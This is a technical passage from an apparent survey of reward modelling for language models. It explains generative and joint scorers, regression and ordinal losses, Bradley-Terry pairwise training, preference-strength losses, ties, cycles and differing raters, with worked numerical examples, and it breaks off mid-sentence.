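A generative reward model produces its judgement as text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the developer appends the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This is still quick, since the model predicts only one word.

More often, the model first writes a critique and then bases its score on it. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained generative models and models with a scoring layer. Writing critiques raised the best accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of telling correct answers from incorrect ones, from 73.7% to 75.1%, and averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised it to 78.6%. But one critique takes more than 100 times as much computation as one pass through a scoring layer, so 32 take more than 3,200 times as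 much. The researchers considered this much less practical for training a generator, which needs many scores, than for small evaluations. The method failed when the starting model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but worked with a model that had already learned to reason before answering.

People can inspect a critique, but a model can choose the right answer and still give bad reasons, so *EnGRICH* (2026) measures the reasons separately. A language model turns human feedback on a pair of answers into a checklist, extracts the claims from the generated critique, and matches the two lists one to one. The score is 2M/(a + h), where M is the number of matches, a is the number of claims in the critique, and h is the number of items on the checklist. A critique with four claims, three of which match items on a five-item checklist, scores 6/9, or 0.67.

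Juraska and colleagues' second model, GemSpanEval, lists errors instead of writing a general critique. It gives the wording, severity and category of each error, so a translator knows where to look. But the same wording can appear more than once in a text, as it did for 21% of the marked errors in one set of English-German translations, so the model also learned to quote neighbouring words where necessary.

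### Scoring several candidates together

All the designs so far can score an output on its own. *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on creative writing, argues that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference point. Its reward model instead writes criteria for each request and judges which of two texts better meets them. Each judgement gives only a preference between two texts, so ranking eight candidates by comparing every pair takes 28 judgements, while scoring them separately takes eight.

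*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model all the candidate translations at once. A separate scorer maps (x, y) to one number, while a joint scorer maps (x, y_1, …, y_G) to G numbers. The model writes a comparison of the candidates, ranks them, and then assigns scores that follow the ranking. A plausible mistranslation is easier to spot beside a good translation, and the model can attend to small differences when all the candidates are close in quality. Separate scoring often gave the top score to translations of clearly different quality. Such ties are a serious problem for training methods that reinforce outputs scoring above their group's average, because no output is above the average when all the scores are equal.

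When Gemini-2.5-Pro, a large model from Google, read the candidates together, its average ranking accuracy rose from 56% to 70%. Such models are too slow for a training loop, so Yang and colleagues trained a smaller one with 7 billion parameters. It reached 64%, only slightly better than the 62% of a model that read each translation separately and used a scoring layer. Most of the difference came from a set of difficult texts with idioms and slang.

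Joint scores are also comparable only within their group. A translation scored 8 among weak candidates may be worse than one scored 6 among strong candidates, so developers can't use the scores to filter a whole dataset. The order of the candidates can also affect the result. In their tests of backward inference, Wang and colleagues noted that small models ranking a list were strongly biased by the answers' positions.

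### What the input and output cannot reveal

A reward model that reads only x and y can base its score only on what those texts contain and what it learned in training. Suppose someone asks who won last night's match, and the model finished training a month ago. One answer names the home team and the other names the visitors. A rater looks up the result and gives the correct answer 4 and the wrong one 0. If both results seemed equally likely beforehand, the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is 2 for each answer. More ratings of older questions wouldn't help. The same problem arises when a summary adds a detail that the article doesn't mention, since the detail may be true or invented.

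Raters often have information that the reward model lacks. Wang and colleagues encouraged the HelpSteer3-Preference raters to check claims on the web, but a model with a scoring layer can't search. Better instructions don't supply this information. *IRPM* (2026) prompts a generative reward model to check that factual statements are "accurate and verifiable", but without a search tool the model can compare them only with the input and what it learned in training.

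A scorer may also learn some languages better than others in training. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues arranged translations in order of quality and tested how closely each scorer followed that order. For Yoruba, the absolute correlation was 0.81 for COMET-Kiwi and 0.94 for LaBSE. They attributed the difference to COMET-Kiwi's limited calibration on underrepresented languages.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general argument. A generator chooses an output for x, and a scorer assigns a number to every possible output for x. The scorer therefore defines a generator of its own, the one that always picks

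$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y r(x,y)$$

Finding that output may take too much computation, but it exists, and by definition no other text can score higher. If a person writes something better, the scorer will rate it no higher, and possibly lower. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrate this with Prism-src, which scores a translation by how probable a translation model finds it. A German sentence says that a man isn't ill but just has a mighty "Kater", a word that means both "tomcat" and "hangover". Prism-src gave −0.4 to a translation that mentioned a "powerful cat" and −1.6 to the human translation, which mentioned a hangover. A better scorer could have got this right because the clue is in the source, whereas the result of last night's match is not.

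Unlike Prism-src, COMET-QE was fitted to human ratings. Deutsch and colleagues found it less prone than Prism-src to scoring machine translations above human ones, perhaps because its training data included ratings of human translations. A scorer does not have to write better than the systems it judges. Ito and colleagues cite evidence that a translation model used as a scorer can correctly rank systems that, on average, translate better than it does.

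## Fitting the model to ratings by regression

The simplest way to train a reward model is to treat each human rating as the number the model should have produced. If people gave output y_i for input x_i a rating of h_i, the regression loss over n rated outputs is the mean squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_i - r(x_i,y_i)\bigr)^2$$

Böhm and colleagues used this squared-error loss for summaries, and Kreutzer and colleagues used it for translations. Squaring the errors makes large ones count far more than small ones.

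People disagree about the same output, so no single prediction can match all of their ratings. Let h be the rating that a randomly chosen person would give to one particular output, and r the model's score for it. The expected loss is then

$$E\bigl[(h-r)^2\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}(h) + \bigl(E[h]-r\bigr)^2$$

The model cannot change the variance of the ratings, so it can only reduce the second term, which is zero when r equals the average rating that people would give. If half of all readers would give a story a 1 and the other half a 5, the ideal score is 3, the same as for a story that every reader would give a 3.

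Training on individual ratings has the same effect as training on their averages if every output has the same number of raters, because the two losses then differ only by a constant. If the number of raters varies, training on individual ratings gives more weight to the outputs that more people rated.

### Preparing the ratings

Böhm and colleagues only had to average their ratings, which already ran from −1 to 1. Kreutzer and colleagues standardised each student's five-point ratings, averaged the results for each translation, and rescaled these averages linearly to run from 0 to 1.

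Suppose Anna's ratings average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and Ben's average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Anna gives translation P a 3 and translation Q a 2, while Ben gives P a 4 and Q a 5. Both translations have a raw average of 3.5. After standardising, P has a 1 from Anna and a 0 from Ben, which average 0.5. Q has a 0 from Anna and a 2 from Ben, which average 1. Q scores higher because a 5 is unusually high for Ben. If the averages in the whole dataset run from −2 to 2, rescaling adds 2 and divides by 4, so the final targets are 0.625 for P and 0.75 for Q.

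Standardising assumes that all raters saw outputs of similar quality. If Ben received better translations than Anna did, his high average is justified, and standardising removes a real difference in quality.

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) measured how much people's use of the scale matters, using data from 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Raj scored the answers with a reward model trained on preferences from the same dataset, then predicted person j's rating as a_j·r + b_j. Here r is the answer's reward, b_j is the person's predicted rating for an answer with zero reward, and a_j is the number of points that rating changes by for each unit increase in reward.

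With one slope and one offset for everybody, the root mean squared error was 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced it to 23.7, but these lines were unreliable for people with few ratings. Raj therefore pulled each person's slope and offset towards the average for the whole group. The weight on the person's own estimate is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where τ² is the variance of the true values between people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. If someone's own offset comes out at 70, the group's average is 55, τ² is 100 and V is 50, then w is 2/3 and the corrected offset is 65. This brought the error down to 23.3 points, 8.6% less than with a common line. Most of the gain came from the offsets, since correcting only the slopes reduced the error by just 0.7%.

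The correction did not change how often the model ordered two answers correctly (68.3%), because a rising line preserves the order of the scores. It also left an error of 23 points on a 100-point scale, so differences in how people use the scale explain only a small part of the model's error. The correction made the results worse with about three ratings per person and began to help at five. Standardising has a similar weakness, because a mean and standard deviation from three ratings are very uncertain.

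### Levels and order

The regression loss measures how close a model's scores are to the ratings, which is not quite the same as how well the scores order the outputs. Suppose three summaries of one article have average ratings of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4, and two models score them as follows.

| | Human rating | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summary B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
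| Summary C | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.033 | 0.253 |

Model 1 wrongly ranks B above A, while Model 2 ranks all three correctly. Model 1 still has a much lower regression loss.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the loss into two parts that show why. Let e_i = r_i − h_i be the error on output i, and ē the average error over the n outputs for one input. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i-\bar{e})^2 + \bar{e}^2$$

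The level error, ē², measures how far the scores for this input are too high or too low overall. The other term measures errors in the gaps between the outputs. Model 2's scores are too low by 0.47 on average, so its level error is 0.218, or 86% of its loss. Model 1's level error is only 0.004. Without the level errors, Model 1 would still have a slightly lower loss than Model 2 (0.029 versus 0.036), because Model 2 makes the gaps between C and the other two summaries much too small. Regression penalises a gap of the wrong size whether or not it changes the order.

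Model 2 is better for picking the best summary of this article, though Model 1's pick is rated only 0.2 points lower. Model 1 is better for deciding which summaries are good enough to use. A and B both meet Böhm and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 for a good summary, and Model 1 scores both at 0.5 or above, whereas Model 2 scores all three summaries below 0.5. The main attraction of regression is that its scores have an absolute meaning, so a developer can apply one threshold to outputs for many different inputs.

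Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether learning levels helps by training models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four rated answers. One version used the full regression loss, another dropped the level error, and a third replaced each prompt's average rating with that of a different prompt. Each model then scored the answers to 1,123 new prompts, and the researchers kept the top-scoring 30% across all prompts. At the larger size, human ratings of the answers selected with the full loss averaged 0.12 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 4, than those of answers selected without the level error, and 0.11 points higher than those of answers selected with shuffled averages.

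There is little sign that learning the levels makes the model much worse at ordering texts within a prompt. The larger model put 75.3% of pairs in the right order with the full loss and 76.1% without the level error. In a similar experiment on pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, the full loss did better, with 68.1% against 65.0%. This comparison somewhat favours the full loss, because the researchers had chosen the training settings for that version and reused them for the others.

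However, a threshold may not carry over to other data. The same researchers set a threshold for each of six released reward models, three trained on ratings and three on preferences, to keep 30% of the answers in one half of a HelpSteer test set. For five of the six, the threshold kept 26% to 35% of the answers in the other half but 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Better answers in HelpSteer2 could explain part of the increase. But average human ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly differ from prompt to prompt, while differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores. Some answers therefore pass the threshold because of the prompt they respond to.

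### Unequal steps on the scale

Mean squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, but raters may not have meant the steps to be equal. The problem is clearest when the levels were first defined by descriptions. The labels that Peng and colleagues inferred from chatbot users' replies have four levels after unclear cases are removed: the user rejects the answer, corrects an error in it, engages with it, or expresses satisfaction. Numbering these 1 to 4 preserves their order, but the gap between correcting an answer and engaging with it is probably larger than the gap between engaging with it and being satisfied.

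Ordinal regression uses only the order. With K levels, the model answers K − 1 yes-or-no questions: is the level above 1, is it above 2, and so on. If c is the true level and p_k is the probability that the model gives to "above k", the loss for one output is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Bigl[\mathbb{1}(c>k)\log p_k + \bigl(1-\mathbb{1}(c>k)\bigr)\log(1-p_k)\Bigr]$$

where the indicator 𝟙(c>k) is 1 if the true level is above k and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to an answer whose true level is 3. The right answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no, so the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.9 = 0.72. Nothing in this calculation depends on how far apart the levels are.

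To combine these probabilities into one score, Peng and colleagues' reward model, WildReward, uses

$$r(x,y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} p_k$$

In the example, this is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6, the average level under the model's predicted probabilities. The steps between levels can differ in size during training, but this average counts each step as one point, which brings back part of the problem that ordinal regression was meant to solve. A developer who knew that one step mattered more could give its probability a larger weight.

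WildReward was trained without preference pairs but did well on several tests. Its 8-billion-parameter version chose the better answer 69.7% of the time on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length. The best of eight conventional reward models, some with 70 billion parameters, reached 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, WildReward scored 86.0%, well below the highest score of 95.1%. Both the data and the loss were unusual, so these results do not show how much ordinal regression contributed.

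The larger the gap between WildReward's scores for two responses, the more likely it is to have ranked them correctly. Peng and colleagues converted the gaps to probabilities of a correct ranking, using half of a test set to fit the conversion. On the other half, the predicted probability differed from the actual accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM. Keeping only the pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half of the total, raised accuracy from 78% to 87%.

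Evidence that the scores are comparable across prompts is weaker. On 948 answers from conversations outside the training data, WildReward was better than models trained on preferences at separating answers that had pleased users from answers that had not. But the test labels came from the same procedure as WildReward's training labels, which gave it an advantage. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included WildReward in their test on HelpSteer, where people had rated the answers directly. The 30% of answers that WildReward scored highest had an average human rating of 3.24. For the six other reward models, the average was between 3.20 and 3.33.

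*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies ordinal regression to graded preferences between two answers and learns the thresholds between grades along with the reward.

A related approach keeps the squared error but applies it to ranks. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, developed it for simulated robots. Their method draws one recording of the robot's behaviour from each rating level, ranks the recordings by predicted reward, and compares the ranks with the levels:

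$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - c_i)^2$$

Here n is the number of levels, c_i is the level of recording i, and R_i is its rank, both counted from 0. For the three summaries above, with C at level 0, B at 1 and A at 2, the loss is 0 for Model 2 and 0.67 for Model 1, whereas Model 1 has the lower loss under ordinary regression. Exact ranks change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient for training, so the method uses smoothed ranks. For the values 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the smoothed ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2.

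Eight participants each rated 100 recordings per task and chose how many levels to use, with choices ranging from 4 to 12. Robots trained on the resulting rewards learned faster than robots trained with an earlier method that sorts predicted rewards into fixed intervals. The experiments did not involve text. Ranks also discard the absolute levels that make regression scores useful for setting thresholds.

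### Learning from a few hundred or a few thousand ratings

A network with millions of parameters can memorise a small set of ratings without learning anything that applies to new outputs. Böhm and colleagues trained on 1,600 summaries at a time and kept the rest for validation and testing. They reduced the risk of memorisation by keeping BERT's weights fixed. With the regression loss, their model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.49 with human ratings, compared with 0.31 for a network that started from pretrained word vectors and had to learn how to represent whole texts.

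Kreutzer and colleagues also started from little more than word vectors, and had human ratings for just 800 translations. They added an auxiliary set of 90,000 automatically scored examples. A general translation system produced nine translations for each of 10,000 sentences, and each translation's score was its BLEU against a reference. During training, each batch came from the auxiliary set with probability 0.8 and from the human ratings with probability 0.2. Because the human set was so small, each translation in it still appeared in training more than 20 times as often as each auxiliary one.

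The extra data helped keep the model from fitting the ratings too closely, but it also made the reward partly an imitation of BLEU and required references for those 10,000 sentences. The human ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, like BLEU, but the two scales are not equivalent. A translation with a BLEU score of 0.3 can be decent, while a rescaled human rating of 0.3 is below the middle. On 1,314 new translations, the predicted rewards had a modest rank correlation of −0.22 with the rate of edits needed to turn the translation into the reference, where −1 would be ideal. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the model had still overfitted.

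Huang and Kochmar (2024), in *REFEREE*, kept the automatic scores and the human ratings apart. Their model rates simplified sentences from the original and the simplification alone, and it learned in three stages, all with squared error:

1. Existing systems simplified about 200,000 sentences from the web, and the model learned to predict scores that a computer can calculate for them, such as similarity to the original, fluency and reading level. The researchers spoiled 40% of the outputs by deleting, scrambling or swapping text, so that the model would also see bad ones.
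2. The model trained on 1,536 sentences that had reference simplifications, with BLEU and two other reference-based scores as additional targets.
3. The researchers fine-tuned it on human ratings of 2,400 simplifications.

The model had a separate output layer for each kind of score, so it could predict BLEU scores and human ratings as different quantities.

To evaluate the model, they took pairs of simplifications that three annotators had ranked the same way and counted how often the model agreed. The score is agreements minus disagreements, divided by the total number of pairs. Fine-tuning on human ratings alone gave 0.242, which corresponds to agreement on 62% of pairs. All three stages together gave 0.360, or 68%. The stage with references did not help, since leaving it out gave 0.374. Leaving out the spoiled sentences lowered the score to 0.289.

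Pretraining did not fully make up for a shortage of ratings. On a dataset with only 600 rated simplifications, the model's fluency scores correlated at 0.48 with human ratings, while LENS, a learned metric that uses references, reached 0.76 without any training on that dataset. Huang and Kochmar thought this was probably because many of the simplifications came from older systems that were not used in pretraining.

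## Fitting the model to pairwise preferences

When raters only choose between two outputs, the reward model has no ratings to reproduce. Training therefore needs a rule that converts the model's scores for the two outputs into the probability that a rater prefers one of them. The loss then penalises the model for assigning low probability to the raters' actual choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the default for pairwise data.

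### From scores to a loss

Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to rank players in tournaments, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each player has a positive strength γ, and player 1 beats player 2 with probability γ_1/(γ_1 + γ_2). In reward modelling, the players are outputs for the same input. Writing each strength as e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_1) gives

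$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}} = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of preferring either output, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula from assumptions about raters. Suppose every output has one true reward r, but each rater perceives it with a personal error b. The rater chooses y_1 if r_1 + b_1 is greater than r_2 + b_2, that is, if b_2 − b_1 is less than r_1 − r_2. If the difference between the errors follows the standard logistic distribution, the probability that the rater chooses y_1 is σ(r_1 − r_2). A normal distribution would give Thurstone's 1927 model instead.

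If the choices are independent, the probability of all n of them is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging gives the pairwise loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\bigl(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\bigr)$$

Here y⁺ is the output the rater preferred and y⁻ is the other one. For a single pair with a gap of Δ = r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻), the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). Its size is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.95 when the model scores y⁻ 3 points above y⁺, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is wrong to state that the gradient is largest when the two scores are similar. An easy pair with a wrong label therefore produces a larger gradient than a close call does.

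### Pairs made from ratings

Ratings can also supply the preferences. N rated outputs for one input give N(N−1)/2 pairs. Böhm and colleagues had five summaries for each of 500 articles, which makes 10 pairs per article and 5,000 in total. The extra pairs add no new judgements, and one mistaken rating affects four of an article's ten pairs.

For summaries i and j with human ratings h_i and h_j, their loss is

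$$L_{ij} = -\mathbb{1}(h_i>h_j)\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\mathbb{1}(h_j>h_i)\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)$$

If the ratings are equal, both indicators are 0 and the pair adds nothing to the loss, however different the model's scores for the two summaries are. Ties are probably common in such data, because the average of five ratings on a three-point scale can take only eleven values. To learn from ties, a developer could give each order a weight of one half, which makes the loss smallest when the two scores are equal.

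The three summaries used earlier to illustrate regression had human ratings of 0.8 (A), 0.6 (B) and −0.4 (C), so the preferences are A over B, A over C and B over C.

| Preference | Gap, Model 1 | Loss, Model 1 | Gap, Model 2 | Loss, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.1 | 0.744 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| A over C | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.341 | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| Mean | | 0.486 | | 0.469 |

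Regression strongly favoured Model 1, but the pairwise loss favours Model 2, which has all three pairs in the right order. The difference in loss is small because the loss also depends on the size of the gaps, and Model 1 has a larger gap between B and C. If both models' scores were ten times as large, the mean loss would be 0.438 for Model 1 and 0.043 for Model 2.

That example also shows that once a model puts every training pair in the right order, it can always reduce its loss further by inflating its scores. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained for only one pass through the preferences because further passes led to overfitting, whereas they trained their regression models for two passes through the ratings. Converting ratings into pairs also loses information, since A's narrow lead over B counts as much as its wide lead over C. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues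 found such pairs less useful than preferences that raters had stated directly.

### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

Let c(x) be any function of the input alone, and define a second reward r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x). For any two outputs for the same input,

$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1)+c(x)-r(x,y_2)-c(x) = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

The pairwise loss depends on the scores only through these differences, so it is the same for r and r′ on every dataset. For example, adding 100 to Model 2's scores for A, B and C leaves its mean loss at 0.469. More comparisons of this kind would not distinguish r from r′. Fang and colleagues describe the data as a graph in which each comparison links two outputs. Outputs for different prompts are never linked, so the graph splits into separate pieces, each with its own unknown constant.

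A summary that scores 2 for one article is therefore not necessarily better than a summary that scores 1 for another, and no single threshold separates good outputs from bad ones. Wang and colleagues built their best model by taking a regression model that predicted ratings from 0 to 4 and training it on preferences. The resulting model gave the answers in RewardBench, a collection of test pairs, scores from −33.5 to 2.65. An answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or worse answer in its pair. The researchers recommend regression models for filtering data by an absolute threshold.

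In practice the constants are not random, because one network computes the scores for all inputs and may learn sensible levels even though nothing in the loss ensures this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of HelpSteer answers, and the selected answers were about as good whether the models were trained on preferences or on ratings.

Methods that compare outputs for the same input are unaffected. If a generator writes G outputs for one input and training rewards each by its distance from their average, the constant cancels:

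$$\bigl[r(x,y_i)+c(x)\bigr]-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\bigl[r(x,y_j)+c(x)\bigr] = r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r(x,y_j)$$

Choosing the best of several outputs is safe for the same reason. But a training method that compared every score with one average over all inputs would reinforce weak outputs on inputs where the constant happened to be high.

Comparing answers to different prompts would reveal the differences between constants. Sun and colleagues tried this with simulated raters, and the resulting reward models were better than those trained on same-prompt pairs. They attribute this to label noise, because two answers from one generator to one prompt are often about equally good. Pairs from different prompts tend to have larger gaps in reward. If the true rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 1, a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model labels about 67%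 of pairs correctly, compared with 84% if the variance is 10. The advantage mostly disappeared when they paired the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt.

It is unclear whether this would work with people. The simulated raters were existing reward models, which can easily score both a poem and a piece of tax advice. A person might find it hard to say which is the better answer. And if those reward models were themselves trained on same-prompt comparisons, how their scores compare across prompts is partly arbitrary too.

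### Using the strength of a preference

The basic loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. HelpSteer2-Preference records the strength m of each preference as 1, 2 or 3, and Wang and colleagues compared two ways of using it. The margin loss, which Meta had introduced for its Llama 2 models, subtracts the strength from the gap:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-m), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{margin}}}{\partial\Delta} = -\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta-m)\bigr)$$

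Wang and colleagues' own scaled loss multiplies the whole loss by the strength:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{scaled}}}{\partial\Delta} = -m\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

The table gives the size of the gradient, which is how hard training pushes the two scores apart.

| Gap Δ | Strength m | Basic loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
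| −3 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The margin loss keeps widening the gap between the two rewards until it is well above the margin m, even if the pair is already in the right order, but its gradient never exceeds 1. The scaled loss has a gradient up to three times as large when the model gets a strong preference wrong, and that gradient shrinks once the order is right. Scaling the loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data.

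Wang and colleagues prefer the scaled loss, which also did better on their benchmark. They argue that the margin loss can disturb predictions that are already correct, and that the scaled loss should be less sensitive to labelling errors because raters seldom get the direction of a strong preference wrong. With the scaled loss, however, a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with slight ones. If two raters find A slightly better than B and a third finds B much better, the total weight is 2 for A and 3 for B, and the loss is smallest when the model gives A a 40% chance of being preferred.

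Some developers instead convert the strength of a preference into a probability, p, and use the loss −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ). The loss is smallest at Δ = log(p/(1−p)), so the target gap is 2.9 when p is 0.95 and 0.6 when p is 0.65.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that all three methods rely on hand-picked numbers and lack a model of how people choose a grade. This criticism is fair for margins and scaling factors but less fair for soft labels, because p has a clear meaning (the share of people who would prefer the first output) and developers can estimate it by asking several raters.

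### Learning where the grades begin

The alternative in *Beyond Binary Preferences* is to treat the grade as an ordered category that depends on the gap s = r(x,y) − r(x,y′). Six thresholds divide the possible gaps into seven intervals, from "much worse" through "about equal" to "much better". With thresholds ζ_lower and ζ_upper at the ends of a grade's interval, the probability of that grade is

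$$P(\text{grade}\mid s) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}}-s)-\sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}}-s)$$

Suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the negative ones mirror them, and the gap is 1. The probability of "slightly better" is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 0.24. "Better" has a probability of 0.26, "much better" 0.12 and "about equal" 0.20, which leaves 0.18 for the three grades that favour the other output.

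One version of the training loss is the negative logarithm of the observed grade's probability. Another adds a penalty for each threshold that the score gap falls on the wrong side of, so larger errors receive larger penalties. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model. If the model can place every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by a number above 1 always lowers the loss, so the researchers added a penalty on large thresholds. The method still uses only differences between scores, so the constant for each input remains unknown.

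The researchers trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3. They compared average scores on two benchmarks for the margin, scaled and soft-label losses and three versions of the new method. The version with mirrored thresholds came first in 7 of 12 comparisons. This advantage is modest, and training every model for eight passes through the data may have hurt the older losses, since Wang and colleagues had found one pass best for Bradley-Terry training.

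The new method was clearly better at predicting strength of preference. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Models trained with the older losses, with thresholds fitted after training, predicted the exact grade at most 16.1% of the time and came within one grade at most 48.7% of the time.

The paper also reports that wrongly ordered pairs on RewardBench had an average score gap of 0.5, compared with 3.8 for the basic loss. This reduction is hard to interpret because the penalty on large thresholds tends to keep all the scores small, which may account for part of it.

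Learned thresholds can also adjust for some of the raters' grading habits. Shifting all the training labels by one grade barely changed the benchmark results. But the two vendors behind HelpSteer3-Preference used the grades differently, and a single set of thresholds cannot fit both.

### Response times and agreement as signs of strength

People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time a rater takes could show its strength without an extra question. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of the times, and only within groups such as the answers of one rater, because some people are faster than others. They sort a group's comparisons from the fastest to the slowest and train the model to produce gaps s_1 to s_k in the same order:

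$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{s_i}}$$

Each term is the probability that comparison j has the strongest preference among those not yet ranked. The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. This comparison is always ranked last, so the loss also pushes every gap above zero. With one comparison in the group, the fraction is σ(s_1), and the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

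With simulated choices and response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training using 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared chatbot answers, response times did not help. The workers also had to grade the strength of their preference and justify it, which probably obscured how long the choice itself took.

Agreement among the four raters of each pair was a better signal than stated preference strength. Ranking comparisons by agreement raised the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Ranking them by stated strength ("slight" or "clear") raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Measuring agreement costs more, though, because each pair needs several raters.

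### Ties, cycles and differing raters

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of ties as a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. The model divides all the probability between the two outputs, so raters can't say that the two are equally good. Developers usually forbid ties or discard them, and Wang and colleagues did both for HelpSteer2-Preference. The pairs they discarded as ties were useful evidence that the two scores should be close. This limitation is the easiest to address, because statisticians have had versions of the model with ties since the 1960s, and the graded framework has an interval for them.

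Cycles are a deeper problem. Suppose a third of readers rank three stories A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Every reader is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No three scores can reproduce this, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all the stories the same score. Fang and colleagues explain that five outputs have ten pairwise probabilities, but Bradley-Terry has only four free numbers to describe them. Regression would not help, because any model that gives each output a single score puts the outputs in one order.

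Differing raters cause trouble even with two outputs. If 60% of readers always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one, the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The gap would be the same if every reader were nearly indifferent and chose the short answer 60% of the time. A generator trained on this reward would learn to write short answers for everybody. A mixture model keeps the groups apart by giving each its own scores:

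$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{g}\omega_g\,\sigma\bigl(r_g(x,y_1)-r_g(x,y_2)\bigr)$$

Here ω_g is the share of raters in group g. Fang and colleagues note that such models are notoriously hard to analyse, and developers would still have to decide whose reward the generator should follow.

### Whether correct order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need accurate preference probabilities. If it is used only to pick the best of several outputs, any score that ranks them correctly is enough. For example, r, 10r and e^r all lead to the same choice.

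A reward model that ranks outputs correctly is enough for picking the best one, but training a generator usually means raising its average reward, which depends on the gaps between rewards. Suppose one way of answering earns a true reward of 0 half the time and 3 the other half, while another always earns 1. The first has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. A reward model that scored these outcomes 0, 1.5 and 1 would rank them correctly, but the averages would become 0.75 and 1, so training would favor the second. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same point about risky choices when they argue for learning the strength of preferences.

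If order is enough, an ordinary classifier can replace Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues split each pair, label the preferred output 1 and the other 0, and train a classifier f to predict the label from the input and a single output:

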